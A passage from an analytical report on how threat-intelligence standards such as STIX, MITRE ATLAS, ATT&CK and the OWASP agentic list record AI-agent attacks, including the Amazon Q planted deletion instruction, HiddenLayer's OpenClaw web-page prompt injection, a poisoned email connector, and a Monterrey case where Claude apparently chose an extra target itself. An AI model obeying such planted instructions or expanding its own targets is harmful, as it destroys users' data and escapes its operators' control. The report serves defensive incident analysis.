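OASIS allows software that doesn't support an extension to refuse the content or to ignore the extension and process the rest. Refusing would deprive the recipient of the whole warning. Ignoring the extension would leave a valid record that the campaign uses Exploit Public-Facing Application, but the record wouldn't mention an agent or an approval. If the recipient then passed on only what its software kept, the next company wouldn't know that anything was missing.

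The sender can reduce this risk by repeating the main facts in the description and by adding fields to existing objects instead of inventing an "AI agent" object. Software that ignored a new type of object would lose the agent, and any relationships to it would refer to a missing object.

People may not fill in optional fields even when software supports them. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, have basic details such as a title and date, but contributors complete the optional classifications inconsistently.

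### Recording order and branches with Attack Flow

A STIX relationship can have a start time, so an analyst can put the steps of an attack in order. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed Attack Flow, an extension of STIX, to show how one step led to another. Its main objects are actions, which are usually labeled with an ATT&CK technique, and conditions, which can lead to one action if true and another if false. "And" and "or" operators show whether the next step needed all the earlier ones or just one of them.

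Attack Flow would improve the GTG-1002 record considerably. An analyst could draw the scan, the discovery of a flaw and the break-in as connected actions, and place the condition "the operator approves" before the break-in to link the approval to the step it allowed. The analyst could also show the agent's retries as repeated actions.

It works less well for choices that the agent made by itself. In the gift-exchange example, the worker's agent copied a spreadsheet on Monday and read an email on Tuesday. Someone with both records might draw this:

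```
Sign in
  → condition: does an email contain the list?
      true  → read the email
      false → list the accounts → copy the spreadsheet
```

The diagram is wrong because the agent didn't test that condition on Monday. It chose a different route without opening the mail program. Two separate flows would be accurate, but neither would show that the other route had been available.

For Caldera, an analyst could draw every possible path from the planner's list of actions, but an agent has no such list. The nearest equivalent would be to run the same agent many times on a copy of the network and count how often it took each path. If it read the email in 70 runs out of 100, a defender would have a useful estimate of how likely that step was, but only for that model, instruction and network. The investigator would also need the original prompt and access to the same model version, which the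 AI company may have withdrawn.

### What the AI company and the victim can see

Much of the information missing from the record exists, but different organisations hold it. If the attacker uses a model through an AI company's service, the evidence divides roughly like this:

| Evidence | AI company | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Yes | No |
| The model version | Yes | No |
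| Commands the agent requested | Yes | Only those that reached its systems and logs |
| Results of the commands | Whatever the tools sent back to the model | The actual effects, if it kept good logs |
| Human approvals | Those that went through the service | No |
| Steps that people took by hand | No | Yes, but they may look like the agent's |

Neither the victim nor the AI company can complete the record reliably alone, but they could match a request in the company's logs with its effect in the victim's by comparing times and addresses. The victim could use a STIX "sighting" object to confirm that it had seen something from the AI company's record.

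The AI company may also have the wrong name on the account. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole a victim's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account details would have led investigators to the company whose key was stolen.

If the attacker runs a downloadable model on their own machine, no AI company sees the prompts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outsiders can observe less as AI systems move from cloud services to local machines. The paper draws on 14 expert interviews to study how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, and its methods have not yet been tested on real incidents. But its finding about evidence applies equally to delegated attacks. Many of the most revealing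 traces, such as a model's activity data and internal service logs, belong to companies that don't publish them. The paper recommends formal arrangements for sharing this data with independent monitors.

For now, AI companies largely decide for themselves what to share. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates misuse, identifies the people behind it where the evidence allows, and publishes regular reports. Anthropic published indicators of compromise and malware names for one Russian espionage operation in the September report, much more than it made public about GTG-1002.

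### Sharing prompts as indicators

Some researchers want AI companies to share the prompts as well. AI Incident Database's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025) reproduces a post in which the security researcher Thomas Roccia argued for this in response to Anthropic's first misuse report of 2025. He complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and none of the attackers' prompts, so he used AI models to help guess the prompts, such as a request for code to test default passwords on internet-connected cameras, and wrote detection rules for them.

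The security company dogesec has shown how to record a prompt in STIX while keeping its text separate from the analyst's judgement of it. A custom "ai-prompt" object holds the exact words, and a standard indicator records what the prompt seems intended to do and how confident the analyst is. Filigran already offers a connector that imports shared prompts in this form from a collection called PromptIntel.

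Finding the same prompt again is harder. dogesec points out that an exact match fails as soon as an attacker rewords the request, and that the same words can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Roccia's tool, NOVA, combines keywords with a comparison of meaning and a language model's assessment, which should catch more rewordings but makes matches less certain.

Shared prompts would also help some defenders much more than others. If someone tries to manipulate a company's customer-service chatbot, the company can search its logs for similar attempts. A company that GTG-1002 attacked would find nothing in its logs, because the operators sent their prompts to Anthropic. Another AI company could search for those prompts, but a match, such as a request to scan a network and list its services, might come from an ordinary security tester. Since GTG-1002 split its attacks into small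 tasks, a sequence of requests would probably be a better indicator than any one prompt.

There are good reasons not to publish every prompt in full. A prompt might contain a victim's name, stolen passwords or personal information from a copied database. One that got round a model's safeguards could help other attackers do the same. Publication might also show the original attacker how the AI company detected them.

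AI companies could remove names and passwords, or describe the type of request without quoting it. Either would protect victims but make the prompt less useful for matching. STIX also lets the sender mark individual fields with sharing limits, so a record could be public except for the prompt. However, a marking only tells recipients how to handle the text, so a sender who wants to keep the prompt secret has to leave it out.

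### Attribution when attackers use the same model

An analyst using the Diamond Model usually starts with a known corner of the diamond, such as the capability or the victim, and works towards the others. For example, a malicious program (the capability) may contact a server (the infrastructure) whose records reveal other victims. If several events share enough features, the analyst groups them as the work of one adversary.

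For GTG-1002, the capability includes Claude Code, the open-source tools and the group's own framework. An analyst who starts from Claude Code will find a huge number of other users, nearly all of them innocent. Starting from the framework is more promising, unless the group has shared it.

Bollinger and colleagues treat an AI system as the adversary, and believe they are the first to apply this kind of profiling formally to a non-human attacker. Their choice makes sense for an AI system outside human control, which may have no operator directing it. In a delegated attack, the same choice would hide the person who set the goal.

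A shared model weakens attribution by habit because a habit is useful evidence only if it is rare among other attackers. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain group carried out an attack. They then notice an unusual way of naming stolen files, which appears in 80% of the group's attacks but only 2% of everyone else's. The chance that the group was responsible rises to:

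(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

If the naming style instead comes from a popular model and appears in 40% of other attacks, the same calculation gives about 18%, so the clue hardly helps. If the attack also used a server setup found in 50% of the group's attacks and 1% of others, the chance rises to about 92%, provided the two clues are independent. The investigators can therefore still make a strong case from the servers.

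Anthropic's September report warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because individuals now run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier. The report also says that the way GTG-1002 organised its attacks has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, and that public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffolding.

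Yet Anthropic identified operators in the same report. It connected the Russian espionage operation, which it calls GTG-20006, to the group Midnight Blizzard. The targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, and the targeting and methods fitted Russian state espionage. The attackers had automated much of the work, including rebuilding their malware whenever a security product detected it. File hashes would therefore have gone out of date quickly, but the choice of targets remained informative.

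The ShinyHunters cases are similar. The suspected affiliates had their own tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to the same overall operation. One of them also made mistakes that had little to do with AI, such as exposing a server's address and the credentials for several messaging bots.

Scaffolding can be a good clue to an operator's identity if the operator wrote it. GTG-20006's human operators mainly stepped in to revise the instructions that drove their automated workflows, and repeated revisions could reveal a person's priorities and habits. A downloaded framework reveals much less. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for an agent's preferred domains, language quirks and default cloud providers, which they rate as moderately feasible and useful. Such similarities could show that two attacks used the same kind of agent,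 but investigators would need other evidence to show that the same person was behind both.

Anthropic had unusually good evidence in these cases, and even knew that one of GTG-20006's operators spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". A victim might only be able to recover the servers' addresses and work out why it was targeted.

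## An instruction planted in a coding assistant, and the catalogues of attacks on AI

The victim of a delegated attack rarely sees the attacker's instruction, which usually goes to an AI company. In July 2025, however, an attacker put an instruction in an update to the Amazon Q Developer extension, so it reached the victims' own computers. The extension adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software.

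### How the instruction reached users

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the extension's code on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that AWS's automated build settings contained a GitHub access token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code, which AWS's release process automatically included in a release. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), someone with the username lkmanka58 added the code on 13 July, and AWS released it four days later in version 1.84.0.

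The code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent on the user's computer and let it use all its tools without asking the user to confirm anything. It also gave the agent a plain-English instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The instruction suggested some commands, but the agent would have had to find out what was on each computer, decide what to delete, and deal with any errors.

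The attack did no known damage because the malicious code contained a syntax error, a mistake in the code's grammar such as a missing bracket. AWS states that the code did not execute successfully. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, which reproduces the public record of the flaw, adds that the code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the agent. AWS reached its conclusion by inspecting the code, which is good evidence because the same error would have stopped every copy.

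AWS took longer to acknowledge that customers had received the code. In the first version of its bulletin, on 23 July, it wrote only that an unapproved change "was attempted". Two days later it confirmed that the code had gone out with the extension and told customers to remove version 1.84.0.

It also published the file's hash, which works well as an indicator of compromise here because every copy of that version is identical. If the code had worked, a company could have used the hash to find the affected computers, but not to find out what the agent had deleted from them. The same instruction could have led agents on different computers to use different commands and leave different traces.

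### Seven steps, three of which never happened

In ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, MITRE divides the incident into seven steps:

| Step | What MITRE records | Tactic | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker writes the instruction | Resource Development | Yes |
| 2 | The attacker obtains the GitHub token | Credential Access | Yes |
| 3 | The attacker adds the code, which goes out in version 1.84.0 | Initial Access | Yes |
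| 4 | Users run the new version | Execution | Yes |
| 5 | The extension starts an Amazon Q agent | Execution | No |
| 6 | The agent receives the instruction | Execution | No |
| 7 | The agent deletes files and cloud resources | Impact | No |

MITRE quotes AWS's finding about the syntax error in its summary of the case, but writes beside the last step that the prompt "caused Amazon Q agent" to delete files and cloud resources. Readers of the summary will know that the attack failed, but software that collects steps from many cases will count a successful wipe.

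ATLAS labels that step Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101). Since 2025, MITRE has also given each ATLAS technique a maturity level. A "feasible" technique works in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic test, and attackers have used a "realized" one in a real incident. MITRE rates this technique as realized. Another case with the same label is a researchers' test against Claude, so the rating may rest on the Amazon Q incident, in which the agent deleted nothing. That attempt shows that attackers are interested in the method, but a company deciding which threats to tackle first would probably want to know that the attempt failed.

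ATLAS records the order of an attack better than ATT&CK does. In the data format that MITRE used for the July 2026 release, the link between a case and a technique includes the step's number and the step that follows. MITRE counts from S00, so the fifth step looks roughly like this:

```
Amazon Q case employs → Deploy AI Agent
  tactic:   Execution
  step-id:  S04
  leads-to: S05
```

Software can therefore put the steps in order without reading prose, which isn't possible with ATT&CK's alphabetical record of GTG-1002. The `leads-to` field also accepts a list, so an analyst could in principle enter two possible next steps.

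However, the link has no field for who or what chose the step. If the malicious code had worked, all the agent's decisions would have fallen within step 7, whether it ran one command or five hundred. An investigator would know that the deletion followed the instruction, but not what the agent decided in between.

### From image classifiers to agents

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Many of the early cases involve tricking a model that sorts things into categories, for example by altering a picture so that a face recognition system identifies the wrong person. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, the catalogue had 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE had imported 14 of the catalogue's 16 tactics from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

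The July 2026 release also has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations for attacking a model. MITRE has reworded most of the borrowed tactics to fit AI. In ATLAS, for instance, an attacker uses Discovery to "figure out your AI environment".

The first sentence of each definition shows what MITRE expects attackers to be after:

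| Role of AI in the first sentence | Tactics |
|---|---|
| An AI system, or information about it, is what the attacker is after | 9, such as Initial Access, Exfiltration and Impact |
| AI carries malicious code, helps the attacker stay in, or guards the system | 3: Execution, Persistence and Defense Evasion |
| The sentence doesn't mention AI | 4: AI Attack Staging, Resource Development, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access |

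None of the 16 is for an attacker who uses AI against an ordinary network.

MITRE and Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, added the first group of techniques about agents in the autumn of 2025. Zenity lists 14 techniques and sub-techniques, and in all of them the AI system belongs to the victim. An attacker can, for example, plant false information in an agent's memory so that it affects later conversations, change the agent's settings, find out which tools it has, or use those tools to send data out.

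ATLAS has grown quickly since then. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and Verizon helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The paper describes ATLAS as covering attacks "targeting AI-enabled systems". It also reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so the details of an entry can change much faster than in ATT&CK.

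### Three roles for AI in an attack

Suppose the office in the gift-exchange story has an AI assistant that draws the names and can read everyone's calendar and send email. The worker could involve AI in her scheme in several ways:

- **AI as the target.** She gives the assistant false information so that it pairs her with the most generous person in the office.
- **The victim's agent turned against the victim.** She hides an instruction in a calendar entry. When the organiser asks the assistant what is on this week, it reads the entry and emails her the list.
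- **The attacker's agent.** She tells an agent of her own to find out who has her name, and it signs in to the reception computer and copies the spreadsheet.

The office can defend against the calendar trick by changing its assistant, perhaps by making it ask before sending an email. The office can't change the settings of the worker's own agent, so it has to protect the computer instead, as it would against a person.

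The agent in the Amazon Q case combines two of these roles. It was the victims' software and would have acted with their permissions. But the attacker's code would have started a new agent and given it the attacker's goal, much as the worker gives her own agent a goal, rather than misleading an agent that was already working for someone.

Three techniques in MITRE ATLAS come close to describing an attacker's agent. In one of them, AI Agent (AML.T0108), attackers take over an agent on the victim's system and send it commands. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. The company's researchers hid instructions in a web page, and when a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, it ran a script that changed OpenClaw's settings. After that, whenever the user greeted it, OpenClaw fetched tasks from the researchers' server and carried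 them out.

The fifth step of the Amazon Q case is labelled Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), a technique created in January 2026. It covers attackers who start an agent in the victim's environment and give it goals and tools. MITRE notes that the agent may "make decisions and determine how to achieve the adversary's goals", and that the attacker loses some control as a result. This describes a delegated attack concisely and well, and much more clearly than anything in ATT&CK's entry for obtaining AI tools. But the technique applies only to agents in the victim's environment, so it doesn't fit GTG-1002, which ran Claude Code from its own machine and delegated most of a real espionage campaign to it.

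The ATLAS technique Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) covers malware such as LAMEHUG, which gets its Windows commands from a hosted model. It describes this behaviour more directly than ATT&CK's label for exchanging data through a web service. In the LAMEHUG case, however, MITRE files the technique under AI Attack Staging, a tactic it defines as preparing an attack on a "target AI model". LAMEHUG stole documents from ordinary computers and had no such target. MITRE probably chose this tactic because ATLAS has none for attackers who use AI.

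The same assumption affects how MITRE fills in the "target" of a case. SesameOp, malware that Microsoft found in 2025, used a service that OpenAI runs for software developers to relay the attackers' commands and the stolen results. The attackers were spying on another organisation, but MITRE lists the target as "OpenAI Assistants API". For LAMEHUG, it lists Ukraine's security and defence sector, which is more useful.

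The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list, from a non-profit group that works on software security. It and ATT&CK divide up the roles differently:

| Catalogue or entry | AI as the target | The victim's agent turned against the victim | The attacker's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS as a whole | Yes, in most of the tactics | Yes, including the 14 techniques from 2025 | Partly |
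| ATLAS: AI Agent | The attacker manipulates the agent first | Yes | No |
| ATLAS: Deploy AI Agent | No | Yes, if the attacker starts the victim's own software | Only in the victim's environment |
| ATLAS: Generate Malicious Commands | No | Yes, if the model is on the victim's system | Yes, but only for the commands |
| OWASP list | Yes, for agents | Yes | No |
| ATT&CK | Prompt injection, since October 2026 | Prompt injection, since October 2026 | As a resource the attacker obtained |

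### Whose goal has changed?

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes goal hijacking, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* also mentions misuse of tools and abuse of identities and privileges. The last two risks are cascading failures and rogue agents, according to NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI systems.

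These are risks to organisations that run agents. GTG-1002's agent does not fit well under "Rogue agents", despite the name, because it was mostly doing what its operators wanted.

Goal hijacking is first on the list. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines it as manipulating an agent's natural-language input to alter its intended goals. The definition fits the calendar trick well, because the assistant was helping the organiser until it read the entry. It fits Amazon Q less well, because the new agent would have had no earlier goal to alter, and the supply-chain category seems a better match.

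Descriptions of such lists can also exaggerate the incidents behind them. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the Amazon Q incident as an attack that "weaponized" a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installs. That figure counts installs of the assistant, not of the version with the malicious code, and the code failed to start an agent on any of those computers.

Researchers and standards bodies also classify attacks on AI by goal, but they may mean someone else's goal. On 9 November 2026, the American standards agency NIST released a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026), with a new index of attacks on agents. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

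In NIST's scheme, the goal in question is therefore the attacker's, whereas in OWASP's it is the goal of the agent under attack. ATLAS has separate labels for giving an agent a goal at the start, which is part of Deploy AI Agent, and for changing its instructions later through prompt injection. Four cases show why these distinctions matter:

| Case | Attacker's goal | Agent's goal | Did the attacker change the agent's goal? |
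|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Postmark connector, 2025 | Copy users' emails | Send an email for the user | No |
| Amazon Q, if the code had worked | Delete files and cloud resources | The same | No, the agent would have started with it |
| HiddenLayer's OpenClaw test | Run commands on the user's computer | Complete what looked like the user's own to-do list | Yes |
| Monterrey water utility | Apparently to steal data | Get into the gateway | No, Claude apparently added it |

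The Postmark case involved a connector that let AI agents send email. According to MITRE, an attacker published a harmless copy of it, waited until the copy had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly copied every email to the attacker. An agent using this version would still have been trying to do what its user asked. An analyst could therefore identify the attack by asking what the attacker wanted, but not by looking only for changes in the agent's goals.

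The Monterrey case is harder to classify under either OWASP or ATLAS. Nobody seems to have manipulated Claude into targeting the gateway, so it isn't goal hijacking. The operator didn't give Claude that goal at the start either. ATLAS's remark about losing control comes closest, but it is a sentence in a description, so an analyst can't attach it to a particular step.

The two American agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, where most other organisations use "AI", so someone searching several catalogues for "AI agents" could easily miss NIST's entries.

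### What falls between ATLAS and ATT&CK

Suppose the worker gives the same agent the same request twice, once on her own laptop and once on the reception computer. For the first case, an analyst would use ATT&CK's broad label for obtaining AI tools. For the second, the analyst could use ATLAS's Deploy AI Agent, which is explained as including agents that may decide how to reach the goal. The agent had equal freedom both times, so the labels differ only because of where it ran.

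An analyst studying delegated attacks therefore has to search both catalogues and match their labels, which have begun to diverge. Many ATLAS techniques repeat one from ATT&CK and link to it. For example, both catalogues have Process Discovery, and the ATLAS version adds that an attacker might be looking for AI software. But ATLAS still links its Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005, which ATT&CK has used only for hiding since April 2026. ATLAS also links two techniques, one for stealing credentials by exploiting a flaw and one for getting past defences, to the same ATT&CK number, T1211. This looks like a simple mistake, but software that follows the links would confuse the two.

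Network defenders may also overlook useful methods in ATLAS if they think of it as a catalogue for companies that build AI. ATLAS contains many examples of text that misleads an agent, because attackers use such text against companies. Defenders could use the same methods against an attacker's agent, as Tracebit did with its fake security report.

The gap matters most when an attack involves two agents. An attacker's agent might break into a company, find an AI assistant with access to the payroll, and plant an instruction for it. The new prompt injection techniques in ATT&CK would let an analyst record what happened to the company's assistant, but the analyst would have no label for the attacker's agent choosing to plant the instruction.

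### The case for keeping them apart

Most companies facing an attacker's agent need ordinary network security, which doesn't require a catalogue of attacks on AI. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) that it has responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It concludes that the frameworks do not change attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, or the flaws they target. It advises taking unnecessary systems off the internet, repairing known flaws, limiting what each account can do and dividing up networks.

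This comes from people who have handled the incidents, so it strongly supports the reply that ATT&CK describes behaviour, whoever chose it. However, CISA adds that the frameworks increase "the variety of attack paths pursued". The list of techniques for any one attacker can therefore get longer and less predictable even if the overall catalogue stays the same.

The two catalogues also have different standards of evidence. MITRE generally adds techniques to ATT&CK after attackers have used them. ATLAS accepts techniques that have worked only in research, because companies want to know about a weakness in their AI systems before criminals exploit it. Of the 25 ATLAS cases numbered 35 to 59, seven are real incidents and 18 are exercises by researchers. One of the seven is a malware prototype whose hidden instructions, meant to fool AI-based security tools, failed against every model Check Point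 Research tried. If MITRE merged the catalogues, it would have to leave out much of ATLAS or relax the rule that makes ATT&CK a guide to what attackers do.

Adding attacks on AI to ATT&CK would also lengthen an already long catalogue, and a firm that doesn't train models has little use for entries about poisoned training data. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends that software teams consider ATLAS partly because it is more focused than ATT&CK.

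These are good reasons to have two catalogues, but the attacker's agent doesn't have to be left out of both. MITRE could widen Deploy AI Agent to include agents that run on the attacker's own machines, and add a matching technique to ATT&CK. GTG-1002 would easily meet ATT&CK's standard of evidence.

An optional field for the controller would give more detail, and it would be easier to add to ATLAS than to ATT&CK because ATLAS already stores separate information for each step of a case. In the Amazon Q record, the value would be "person" for writing the instruction, obtaining the token and adding the code, "script" for starting the agent, and "AI agent" for the deletion. MITRE would need one more field to show that the last two steps, starting the agent and the deletion, never happened.
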